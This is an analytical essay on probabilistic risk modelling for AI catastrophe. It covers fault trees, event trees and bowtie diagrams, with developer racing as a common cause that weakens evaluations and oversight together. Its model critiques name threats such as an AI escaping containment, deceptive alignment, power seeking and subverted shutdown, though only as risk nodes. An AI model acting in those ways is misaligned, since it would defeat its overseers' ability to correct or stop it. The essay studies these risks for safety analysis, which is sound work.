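Conditions about what AI systems can do are better candidates for an ellipse. If no system is capable of a certain kind of attack, nobody can use one to carry it out. Similarly, the scenario in Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) cannot begin unless AI can become superintelligent by improving itself. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which assessors effectively search for necessary conditions by examining how each capability of a system, and each thing its setting allows it to do, can act as a bottleneck.

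Even these conditions are usually necessary for only some kinds of harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating capability, autonomy and access to the outside world as a universal checklist. An AI that escapes human control needs some autonomy, but people can do severe harm with a system that has very little. "The system can act autonomously" could therefore be the condition on an inhibit gate for loss of control, but not on one for AI catastrophes in general. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, and that analysts must check the other pathways before drawing conclusions about overall risk.

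The wording also affects whether a condition is necessary and how easy it is to assess. "A system capable of the attack exists" is almost certainly necessary, but it is so vague that it is hard to assign a probability. "A system that scores above 80 per cent on a certain test exists" is much easier to check, but a system that scores 75 per cent might succeed against a weak target. In that case, meeting the condition raises the risk but isn't necessary for harm.

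### A fraction in the ellipse

Vesely and colleagues describe an alternative form of the gate in which the ellipse contains a fraction. The input is still necessary for the output but leads to it in only that fraction of cases. They use this form mainly for secondary failures, in which a component fails under conditions it was not built for. If three in ten tanks rupture when the pressure exceeds their rating, the input is the excess pressure and the ellipse contains 0.3.

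An analyst could make racing the input and write 0.02 in the ellipse, since harm occurs in 2 per cent of cases under racing. The result is again 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. In this tree, racing no longer guarantees harm, but harm still cannot occur without it.

Placing the gate lower in the tree and adding an OR gate solves that problem. For the evaluation, the analyst can write:

> E ← OR ← evaluation would miss the flaw even without racing (0.1), INHIBIT (0.44) ← developers are racing

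The evaluation catches 90 per cent of flaws without racing but only 50 per cent under racing. Racing therefore makes it miss 40 of every 90 flaws it would otherwise catch, which gives the figure of about 0.44. The probability of a miss is 0.1 without racing and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 under racing, or 0.5 apart from rounding. The model can now represent a partial effect with one number, and the evaluation can fail with or without racing.

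Oversight needs its own gate, with a fraction of 30/90, or about 0.33. Racing then appears twice in the tree, and the result is correct only if the calculation treats both appearances as the same event.

It is tempting to avoid this by using a single gate for everything after the flawed model:

> H ← INHIBIT (0.086) ← M

The flawed model is necessary for harm in the running example, and 0.1 × 0.086 gives the exact answer, 0.0086. But the 0.086 is an average over cases with and without racing. A flawed model gets past both safeguards with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under racing and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 without it. The tree includes neither racing nor these two probabilities.

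The fraction 0.086 could also come from two independent safeguards that each fail about 29 per cent of the time, whether or not developers are racing. Learning that a race had begun would then leave the risk unchanged, whereas in the running example it would raise the probability of harm from 0.0086 to 0.02. An analyst who has only the fraction cannot tell which case applies.

A real race would probably affect more than two steps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race could divert resources from safety research and leave less time for alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Racing could also encourage secrecy and make cooperation between the United States and China harder. An analyst could combine all these effects into one fraction, but would have to re-estimate the whole fraction whenever any of them changed.

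## One condition that weakens several safeguards in a fault tree

In the running example, racing weakens both the evaluation and the oversight. This makes it a common cause, a single condition that raises the chance of several failures at once. Fault tree software normally treats basic events as independent, so a tree that leaves racing out can give the wrong probability of harm even if every number in it is correct. An analyst can fix this by adding racing to the tree as an uncertain event, provided the software handles that event properly.

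### The cost of assuming independence

The plain tree for the running example joins a flawed model (M), a missed flaw (E) and failed oversight (O) with one AND gate. An analyst who does not know whether developers are racing would give E and O their average probabilities. The average for E is 0.26, as before. For O it is

P(O) = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.22

The program multiplies the three probabilities:

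P(H) = 0.1 × 0.26 × 0.22 = 0.00572

The true answer, 0.0086, is 50 per cent higher than the product of the two averages. Both averages are right, but multiplying them assumes that oversight is no worse than usual when the evaluation has missed a flaw. Of the missed flaws, 77 per cent occur under racing, when oversight is at its weakest. Oversight therefore fails 33 per cent of the time when the evaluation has missed a flaw, compared with 22 per cent overall.

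The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let p be the probability of racing, and let dE and dO be the amounts by which racing raises the failure probabilities of the two safeguards. Then

P(E and O) = P(E) × P(O) + p × (1 − p) × dE × dO

Here the last term is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0288, the amount the plain tree leaves out. The term is zero if racing is certain or impossible, or if it affects only one safeguard. It is negative if racing weakens one safeguard and strengthens the other, so the plain tree then overstates the risk.

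Adding safeguards makes the error worse. With a third safeguard that fails as often as oversight does, the plain tree gives a probability of 0.00126, but the true probability is 0.00326, 2.6 times as high. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme case with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide, because nine of the techniques then add no protection.

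Much weaker dependence can still matter. Suppose a bad condition holds 10 per cent of the time, and each technique fails with probability 0.55 when it holds and 0.05 when it does not. Each technique still fails 10 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that all ten fail is about one in 4,000, roughly 2.5 million times the chance if failures were independent.

Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to accept a "safety tax", the money or performance lost by making a system safe. This is close to racing, and Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid techniques with a high safety tax for fear of falling behind. Three of the techniques with a lower tax, including training on human feedback, share five of the other failure conditions, such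 as sudden jumps in AI capability. Racing could therefore both weaken each safeguard and push developers towards safeguards that tend to fail together. The comparison rests on judgement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, so it is better evidence that shared failures exist than of how common they are.

### Racing as a repeated basic event

To correct the running example, the analyst can reuse the paired construction from the house event, which gives each safeguard one version for racing and another for its absence. This time racing (R) is a basic event with a probability of 0.4, and the analyst repeats it wherever it acts:

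E = (E-under-racing AND R) OR (E-without-racing AND NOT R)

The formula for O has the same form, and H = M AND E AND O as before.

R must be the same event everywhere it appears in the tree. If the analyst called it "racing during evaluation" under E and "racing during oversight" under O, the program would treat these as two independent events. Racing could then occur during evaluation but not during oversight, and the result would fall back to 0.00572.

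The next step is to multiply out the formula for H. Each safeguard has two versions, so there are four combinations:

| Versions that fail, together with M | Exact probability | Probability if the program drops NOT R |
|---|---|---|
| E-under-racing, O-under-racing | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| E-under-racing, O-without-racing | 0 | 0.002 |
| E-without-racing, O-under-racing | 0 | 0.0016 |
| E-without-racing, O-without-racing | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
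| Total | 0.0086 | 0.0126 |

In the exact calculation, the two mixed combinations are impossible because they require both R and NOT R. The other two are harm under racing and harm without racing. These cannot both occur, so their probabilities add up to 0.0086.

A fault tree can therefore represent a common cause. The analyst doesn't have to combine separate results by hand, as a house event would require. The tree also includes harm that occurs without racing, which an inhibit gate would leave out, and racing still appears in the cut sets.

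Several conditions are harder to include than one, partly because they may depend on one another. If the analyst adds weak regulation as another basic event, the software will treat it as independent of racing. To make racing more likely under weak regulation, the analyst also has to split R into two versions, which makes the tree larger again. A Bayesian network can represent the same dependence with an arrow.

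### When software ignores the NOT terms

The last column of the table shows what happens if a program drops the NOT terms and adds up the cut sets. Each figure is the product of the events that remain:

- 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.008, for a flawed model, racing and both safeguards failing as they do under racing. This is correct.
- 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.002, for the evaluation failing as it does under racing and oversight failing as it does without racing. The true probability is zero.
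- 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0016, for the opposite mixture, which is also impossible.
- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, for both safeguards failing as they do without racing. The program has lost the factor of 0.6 for the absence of racing, which would reduce this to 0.0006.

The total, 0.0126, is 47 per cent too high. It is a more cautious estimate than the 0.00572 from the tree without racing, but it is further from the correct value.

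Smith and colleagues warn that SAPHIRE's default formula can overestimate the top event when a tree contains NOT gates, by an amount that depends on the tree and its probabilities. One alternative they recommend is a binary decision diagram, which turns the tree into a series of if-then-else questions. The program follows each route that ends in the top event, multiplies the probabilities along it and adds up the routes. If the diagram for the running example starts with R, it has two such routes:

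> Racing (0.4) → M (0.1) → E-under-racing (0.5) → O-under-racing (0.4): 0.008

> No racing (0.6) → M (0.1) → E-without-racing (0.1) → O-without-racing (0.1): 0.0006

The program is again applying the law of total probability. But the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of events, and its size depends heavily on the order of the questions. Some large models are too complex to solve this way. Analysts also find it harder to adjust individual failure scenarios afterwards, for example to account for an operator's attempt at recovery.

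RiskSpectrum, the commercial program that served as a benchmark for RiskA, uses an intermediate method. Bäckström, Gamble and colleagues (2016) explain in *Linking of Event Trees via Analysis Results* that it first finds cut sets without the NOT logic, then checks each one against the complete tree and discards any that would not cause the top event. In the running example, this check would remove the two impossible mixtures. The last cut set would pass, but still without its factor of 0.6, so the remaining cut sets would add up to 0.008 + 0.001 = 0.009, which is only 5 per cent too high.

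The check can fail when analysts split a calculation into stages to save time. Bäckström and colleagues describe a method in which the program saves the cut sets from one analysis and starts another from them. The saved cut sets do not include the NOT logic that produced them, so a later stage can add an event that contradicts an earlier event. Suppose one team analyses the evaluation and another uses its saved results to analyse oversight. The program could then keep the impossible case in which the evaluation fails without racing and oversight fails under racing. The total would be 0.008 + 0.0016 + 0.001 = 0.0106.

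If racing only weakens safeguards, the analyst can avoid NOT gates by giving each safeguard an OR gate and an inhibit gate with a fraction, as described earlier. An exact calculation with R as a shared event again gives 0.0086. Adding the cut set probabilities gives about 0.0100, because some cut sets can occur together and the sum counts those cases more than once. This approach is a reasonable compromise for an analyst whose software cannot solve NOT gates exactly.

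### ASI-PATH: shared influences without numbers

Barrett and Baum developed an early fault tree for AI catastrophe, which they call ASI-PATH. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The route to it starts with a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. Six conditions, joined by AND, must all hold:

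- it is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself
- humans create a seed AI
- containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely

Several of these conditions depend on when humans create the seed AI, so they are not independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Barrett and Baum note that creating it earlier could make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design safe goals. Because early creation would make one condition for catastrophe less likely and another more likely, the correction term in the formula is negative, and multiplying the average probabilities would overstate the risk from those two conditions.

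ASI-PATH also includes measures that could reduce the risk, drawn as decision nodes with arrows into the fault tree. One is a system of review boards that would assess risky research projects. In the part of the model about creating a seed AI, the boards have a separate arrow to every bottom node because they might affect some kinds of project more than others. For example, a board might find it easier to stop a large project that imitates parts of the human brain than to prevent an AI from emerging from existing computer networks.

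Another measure, encouraging safety research, has arrows to 30 bottom nodes in one part of the model. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches to making an AI's goals safe and five ways each could fail, such as a flawed theory or a coding error. Each failure could happen before or during the AI's self-improvement, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 nodes. The separate arrows allow the measure to have a different effect on each node. They also make the shared influence clear, since all 30 failures could become more likely if the effort to encourage safety research collapsed.

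Barrett and Baum were also unsure whether safe goals require measures both before and during self-improvement or just one of them, so they drew an "AND/OR?" gate there. They drew another for the four kinds of measure that developers could build in beforehand. They suggested that analysts could try each combination of gates and perhaps give each a probability.

Ignoring a common cause makes the risk estimate too low with an AND gate and too high with an OR gate. Suppose the measures before and during self-improvement each fail with probability 0.3. If they are independent, an AND gate gives 0.09 and an OR gate gives 0.51. If a common cause makes them always fail together, both gates give 0.3.

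Barrett and Baum did not give ASI-PATH any probabilities because they considered many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research, which they left to future work. That was defensible in a new field, but it left open which arrows matter and how strongly the six conditions depend on one another. The model shows that review boards affect several kinds of project, but not whether they prevent one in ten dangerous projects or nine in ten. Racing is not a node in the model and comes up only in the discussion, as a reason some developers might want to launch a seed AI without first proving that it is safe.

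### A bowtie model with recurring barriers

A study of loss of human control over AI, posted as a preprint in June 2026, has the numbers that ASI-PATH lacks. Its analysts used a bowtie diagram, which has a fault tree on the left, the top event in the middle and an event tree of consequences on the right. On the left are six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. These are the central values from the study's appendix, with the resulting probability for each path:

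| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers and their probabilities of failure | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.6; computing limits 0.4; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.016 |
| Power seeking | 0.18 | Testing and audits 0.5; international governance 0.55; computing limits 0.4 | 0.020 |
| Deceptive alignment (an AI pretends to have safe goals) | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.6; monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.027 |
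| Permanent loss of the ability to correct an AI's goals | 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55; monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; kill switches 0.6; computing limits 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 0.025 |

The analysts treated the threats as mutually exclusive and added up the six paths, which gave about a 12.4 per cent chance of losing control by 2070. To allow for uncertainty, they gave each input a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program repeatedly draws a random value for every input and recalculates the total. The median over 1,000 runs was 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent.

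That interval is very narrow for such an uncertain subject. The analysts contrast it with expert estimates, which run from 10 to 80 per cent for some scenarios. Their assumption of independence is a more likely explanation for the narrowness than the one they give, which is that the model's results are robust. When a model adds up many independent uncertainties, high draws for some inputs tend to cancel out low draws for others.

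Some barriers also appear on more than one path: alignment techniques and computing limits on three each, and monitoring and international governance on two each. The appendix lists each barrier separately for each path, with the same range each time, and the analysts write that each run drew independent values. In a single run, alignment techniques could therefore be given a failure rate of 36 per cent against self-improvement and 54 per cent against deceptive alignment, even though both figures reflect the same uncertainty about how well the techniques work.

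Given the ranges in the appendix, independent draws should produce a 90 per cent interval roughly 3.8 percentage points wide, which is already wider than the published 3.1. Using one draw per run for each recurring barrier, with no other correction, would widen it moderately, to about 4.5 points.

The starting probabilities of the threats matter more. In a sensitivity test, the analysts moved all six to the bottom of their ranges together and then to the top. The chance of losing control was 8.2 per cent at the bottom and 17.9 per cent at the top, both well outside the 90 per cent interval. Comparing these figures with the interval is a little unfair, because they put every threat at its extreme. But if the six starting probabilities rose and fell together and the barriers stayed fixed, the 90 per cent interval would still run from about 9.6 to 16.4 per cent, more than twice the published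 width.

The threats are likely to be correlated, because faster AI progress or racing could make self-improvement, power seeking and deception more likely at the same time. The model has no variable for racing, although the appendix mentions it in notes on several barriers, including kill switches and emergency shutdown.

The analysts acknowledge that assuming barriers are independent may underestimate correlated failures. They also suggest that the slightly longer upper tail of their results reflects the possibility of such failures, but it cannot, because independent draws contain no correlation. Multiplying uncertain numbers, and using ranges that extend further up than down, would produce a longer upper tail even without correlated failures.

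The right side of the bowtie has a similar problem. It covers six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, again with two or three barriers each. The analysts report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 and conclude that mitigation would work in most scenarios. They describe this score as conditional on loss of control, but their formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control, so the score is low largely because loss of control is improbable in the model. International governance is also a barrier on both sides of the bowtie. If weak governance contributed to the loss of control, it would probably hamper the response too, making severe consequences more likely than the model implies.

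### Spread and average

Shared conditions affect the bowtie model in two ways, depending on whether they link separate paths or barriers on the same path. Both effects involve covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

variance of (X + Y) = variance of X + variance of Y + 2 × covariance

average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance

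The model adds the probabilities of different paths, so a condition that raises several of them at once widens the spread of the total but leaves its average unchanged. For the same reason, using the same draw for a recurring barrier would widen the interval without moving its centre. But along a single path, the model multiplies the barriers' probabilities, so a condition that weakens several barriers raises the average, as racing does in the running example.

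Smith and colleagues use two nearly identical pumps to explain the effect on products of probabilities. Each pump fails with the same unknown probability q, and the failures are independent once q is known. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, so its average is 0.2. The probability that both pumps fail is the average of the squares, (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05. Squaring the average instead gives 0.04, which is too low.

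SAPHIRE lets the analyst put such events in a "correlation class", so that each simulation run uses one value of q for all of them. This would suit the recurring barriers in the bowtie model. It suits racing less well, because racing weakens the evaluation and oversight by different amounts. A correlation class also doesn't represent the condition behind the shared uncertainty, so the analyst cannot use it to estimate what would happen without racing.

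How much a shared condition raises the average probability of failure depends on how strongly it affects the barriers. In the bowtie study, each barrier's failure probability can vary by only 0.1 in either direction. Even if all the barriers on a path varied together within those limits, the average chance of losing control would rise only from about 12.9 to 13.1 per cent. A stronger condition would have a much larger effect. For example, the three barriers on the path for deceptive alignment fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. Suppose a condition with a 50 per cent chance of being present raised all three probabilities by 0.2 when present and lowered them by 0.2 when absent. The average chance of all three barriers failing would rise from 0.135 to 0.197, and the probability of the whole path from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, although each barrier's average failure probability would be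 unchanged.

### Correlated failures as an open problem

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established risk analysis techniques on the most advanced AI as "comparatively limited". *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to extend these techniques, and offers a framework and a workbook for assessing a particular AI system. Its priorities for future research include methods to identify and model correlated failures "across multiple AI systems". A typical case might be thousands of AI agents that share a flaw because they run on the same model. This differs from several safeguards failing around one system, but the mathematics is much the same, with the shared model replacing racing as the common condition.

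For a single system, Wisakanto and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They ask assessors to break a scenario into steps and consider how the likelihood of each step depends on the earlier ones. In the running example, an assessor would ask how likely oversight is to fail given that the evaluation has missed a flaw. The correct answer is 0.33, so the calculation is 0.1 × 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.0086, with no separate term for racing. However, an assessor who is not thinking about racing has little reason to answer 0.33 instead of 0.22.

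The framework sorts likelihoods into broad bands, because precise probabilities for unprecedented events would be misleading. Small errors from assuming independence therefore matter less. For example, 0.00572 and 0.0086 (about one in 175 and one in 116) would probably fall in the same band. When many safeguards share a weakness, the error is too large for broad bands to help. In the example with ten techniques, the result was one in ten billion assuming independence and one in 4,000 assuming partial dependence.

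## Conditioning branches in event trees

To include racing in an event tree, the analyst adds a conditioning branch that splits the tree into a world with racing (probability 0.4) and a world without it (probability 0.6). The later steps follow on both sides, with different probabilities on each. The analyst can then calculate the overall risk from a single diagram, whereas a house event requires two runs and a calculation by hand to combine them.

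### The running example, path by path

The tree starts with a planned release and splits on racing. It then asks up to three questions, about the flaw, the evaluation and oversight. A path stops as soon as harm becomes impossible, so a model without a flaw needs no further questions. That leaves eight paths:

| Racing? | What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No flaw | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
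| Yes | Evaluation catches the flaw | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Yes | Evaluation misses it, oversight works | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.012 |
| Yes | Both safeguards fail: harm | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.008 |
| No | No flaw | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| No | Evaluation catches the flaw | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| No | Evaluation misses it, oversight works | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0054 |
| No | Both safeguards fail: harm | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0006 |

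The path probabilities add up to 1, which is a check on the arithmetic. Two paths end in harm, and their combined probability is 0.008 + 0.0006 = 0.0086. This sum is exact because a release can follow only one path, whereas the cut sets of a fault tree may overlap.

The tree also includes outcomes that a fault tree for harm leaves out. One is a near miss, in which a flawed model gets past the evaluation but oversight stops it. The probability of a near miss is 0.012 + 0.0054 = 0.0174. About 69 per cent of near misses happen under racing, compared with 93 per cent of cases of harm, so someone who studied only near misses would underestimate the role of racing in harm.

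### Moving the condition to a later point

Event trees usually follow the order of events, and racing comes first because it began before the evaluation. But the branches can mathematically go in any order, as long as each probability is conditional on all the branches before it.

Suppose the analyst asks about racing only after the evaluation has missed a flaw. This is tempting because it reduces the tree from eight paths to six. The evaluation now comes before the split, so its probability of failure has to be the average, 0.26. The probability of racing has to change too, because a missed flaw is evidence of racing:

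P(R | E) = (0.4 × 0.5) / 0.26 = 0.77

The two paths to harm then have the same probabilities as before, apart from rounding:

0.1 × 0.26 × 0.77 × 0.4 = 0.008

0.1 × 0.26 × 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.0006

An analyst who keeps 0.4 at this point gets 0.1 × 0.26 × (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.00572. This is the same total as in the plain fault tree, so adding the branch for racing has no effect on it.

The mistake is easy to make because the analyst already has the 0.4 figure. Experts can estimate how likely racing is, but few will have considered how likely it is given that an evaluation has just missed a flaw. The analyst doesn't need that second estimate if the tree puts the condition before every step it affects. In the running example, the flaw could still come first and racing second, since racing doesn't affect the flaw. The probability of racing would stay at 0.4, and the tree would have seven paths.

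It is natural to place a condition later in the tree if it arises later. For instance, a rival might announce a release date after the evaluation has finished. The announcement would be a different event from the racing in the example, with its own probability, and it could weaken oversight but not the evaluation.

### Containing the growth in paths

A tree could have three conditions, such as racing, weak regulation and no duty to report incidents, before the same three steps. If each condition and step has two possible values and every path branches on all six, the tree has 2⁶ = 64 paths. Ending some paths early would reduce this to 32, with four for each of the eight combinations of conditions.

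Software can handle 64 paths easily, but an analyst has to supply the probabilities. If every step depends on all three conditions, the analyst needs 24 probabilities for the steps and seven for the conditions (one for the first, two for the second and four for the third). That makes 31, compared with three for the plain tree.

Analysts can reduce the work by grouping paths that lead to the same state. In the running example, a flawed model gets past the evaluation on two paths, one with racing (probability 0.02) and one without (0.006). These could be combined into a single state, "flawed model released", with probability 0.026. If the analysis ends there, grouping doesn't change the total. But oversight also depends on racing, so any later step that includes oversight has to use the revised failure probability of 0.33. Using the overall average of 0.22 gives 0.00572 again. It is safer to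 keep the paths separate until no later step depends on the condition that distinguishes them.

The other common method is to keep the event tree small and put the detail in fault trees. The event tree mainly splits on racing. Both branches lead to the same fault tree, with the house event for racing set to true on one and false on the other. The fault tree gives probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 for these branches, and the event tree supplies their weights, 0.4 and 0.6, which the house event lacked.

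Analysts of fires in nuclear plants use both methods. Prescott, Knudsen and Wood (2022), in *Automated Fire PRA Scenario Modeling in SAPHIRE Using FRI3D*, describe the approach at Idaho National Laboratory. The event tree begins with a particular fire and splits three ways according to what the fire does to the plant:

> Fire → reactor shuts down, with no further complication → existing tree for an ordinary shutdown

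> Fire → outside power fails → existing tree for loss of power

> Fire → a valve operates when it should not → existing tree for loss of coolant

Each fire scenario has its own flag set, which is a saved group of switches. If the fire is certain to disable a component, the flag set marks that component's failure as true.

Some effects of a fire are possible but not certain, such as a pump starting when it shouldn't. Prescott and colleagues give this effect an illustrative probability of 0.4. The analyst adds the unwanted start to the pump's fault tree and joins it by an AND gate to a house event for that fire. The flag set turns the house event on, so the 0.4 counts only on the paths for this fire. An AI risk analyst could treat the extra evaluation failures under racing in the same way.

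Finally, a rule assigns all the paths that end in core damage to one end state for fires. Similar cut sets can appear on several paths, so the program gathers them before it calculates the total. The analyst can still separate the result by fire to see which fire contributes most.

Most of the work is deciding what each fire would damage. Prescott and colleagues describe software, FRI3D, that simulates the fire, calculates which cables and components fail, and builds the event trees and flag sets automatically. No comparable simulation exists for how racing affects a company's evaluations, so an AI risk analyst would have to choose most of the settings by judgement.

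Conditions can also fail to carry over between linked trees. In RiskSpectrum, as Bäckström and colleagues explain, settings attached to one point in an event tree normally apply to every later point, and the analyst can extend them to a linked tree. However, they do not carry over if the next tree starts from a saved list of cut sets. An analyst who saved the evaluation results from the racing branch would have to switch racing on again for oversight. Otherwise, the model might use oversight's failure probability without racing, and the calculated probability of the path to harm under racing would fall from 0.008 to 0.002.

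### Carlsmith's argument as a single path

Some prominent arguments about AI resemble an event tree with only one path developed. The writer lists the steps that would have to happen, gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities. The path ends if any step fails.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The systems that concern him outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. The last column below follows from his figures:

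| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Chance that the path ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 13% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% |
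| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 8% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent but did not give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which steps he had come to think more likely. He had already described the original figures as unstable, with low and high values for the premises giving totals from about 1 to 40 per cent.

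Carlsmith's second premise concerns incentives, mainly those created by the systems' usefulness. He expects these incentives to be strong because many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the world. He discusses racing later, when considering why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. A developer may feel a need to keep up with a competitor or want to stop someone else from deploying first, while regulation and legal costs discourage deployment.

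Competitive pressures affect at least three of the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument. In the third premise, competition can make it attractive to deploy a risky system. In the fourth, he expects less responsible developers to go ahead and others to face pressure to follow or "get left behind". The fifth depends partly on whether people can correct the problem, and he notes that safer methods may put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Racing is therefore a common cause in his argument, but the tree has no branch for it.

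The product is still valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, because each one then already accounts for what those premises imply about racing. But such probabilities are hard to estimate. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine updating on the earlier premises and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, given the first two premises, racing has a probability of 0.5. It adds 15 percentage points to each of the next three premises when present, and its absence takes away 15. Their averages are still 40, 65 and 40 per cent, but the results for the whole argument now differ greatly:

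With racing: 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.12

Without racing: 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.015

The average of the two branches is 6.7 per cent, whereas multiplying the averages without updating gives 5.1 per cent. The gap between the branches is more informative than the average, because catastrophe is almost eight times as likely with racing as without it, and nobody could work that out from the single path. Researchers have since turned Carlsmith's argument into networks, where a condition like racing can have its own node.

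Carlsmith also notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise in a long argument a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. He therefore tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also gave about 5 per cent. This agreement is weak reassurance, because he tried to keep the versions consistent.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, scientific curiosity might lead someone to build a dangerous system even if the incentives to do so were weak. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises.

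### The 2043 forecast

A longer path led to a much lower number in an essay from 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to be $25 an hour. They entered the essay in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 per cent. The essay has ten steps:

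| Step | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
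| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. It would be 1.1 per cent without the five possible derailments, so the estimate is low mainly because of the technical steps, especially cost.

The tree continues the regulation and war branches only on the side where each derailment is avoided. This is legitimate because a derailment means a delay beyond 2043, so the forecast event cannot happen by then. In the running example, the racing branch needs both sides continued, because harm can occur with or without racing.

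Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a depression within 20 years at about 10 per cent, and the chance that it would delay AGI past 2043 at 50 per cent. They multiply the two to get a 5 per cent chance of derailment, which compresses a conditioning branch into one number. That number leaves out any effect of a milder depression on the earlier steps, such as less investment in chip factories. In a footnote, they acknowledge that it might make more sense to estimate chip production after assuming that the derailments don't happen, but they kept their order so that the positive and negative factors stayed together.

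They also warn that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Two errors to look for are leaving out parallel paths to the same outcome and using unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong, and they believe they have avoided both. Their steps are meant to be general enough to cover many kinds of AGI, and they adjusted some figures to account for the earlier steps. For instance, they consider war and regulation more likely in a world on course for AGI.

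The adjustment may still have been too small for the technical steps. If researchers have found the algorithms and a fast way to train them, AI has probably advanced faster than expected, so cheap computation and good robots should be more likely too. If the correct conditional probabilities for cost, robots and chips were 30, 75 and 60 per cent instead of 16, 60 and 46, the total would triple to 1.2 per cent.

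The essay reflects how things looked in 2023, when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited the slow progress of self-driving cars and walking robots as signs that important algorithms were missing. AI agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 60 and 40 per cent look too low for the first two steps. If both steps were certain, the total would still be only 1.7 per cent, but if the cost step were certain as well, it would be about 10 per cent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how soon AI can do most kinds of work cheaply, and progress in software is only partial evidence about that.

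Newer forecasts are much higher. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists and other groups gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists gave this scenario a probability of 14 per cent on average. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave it 12.6 per cent.

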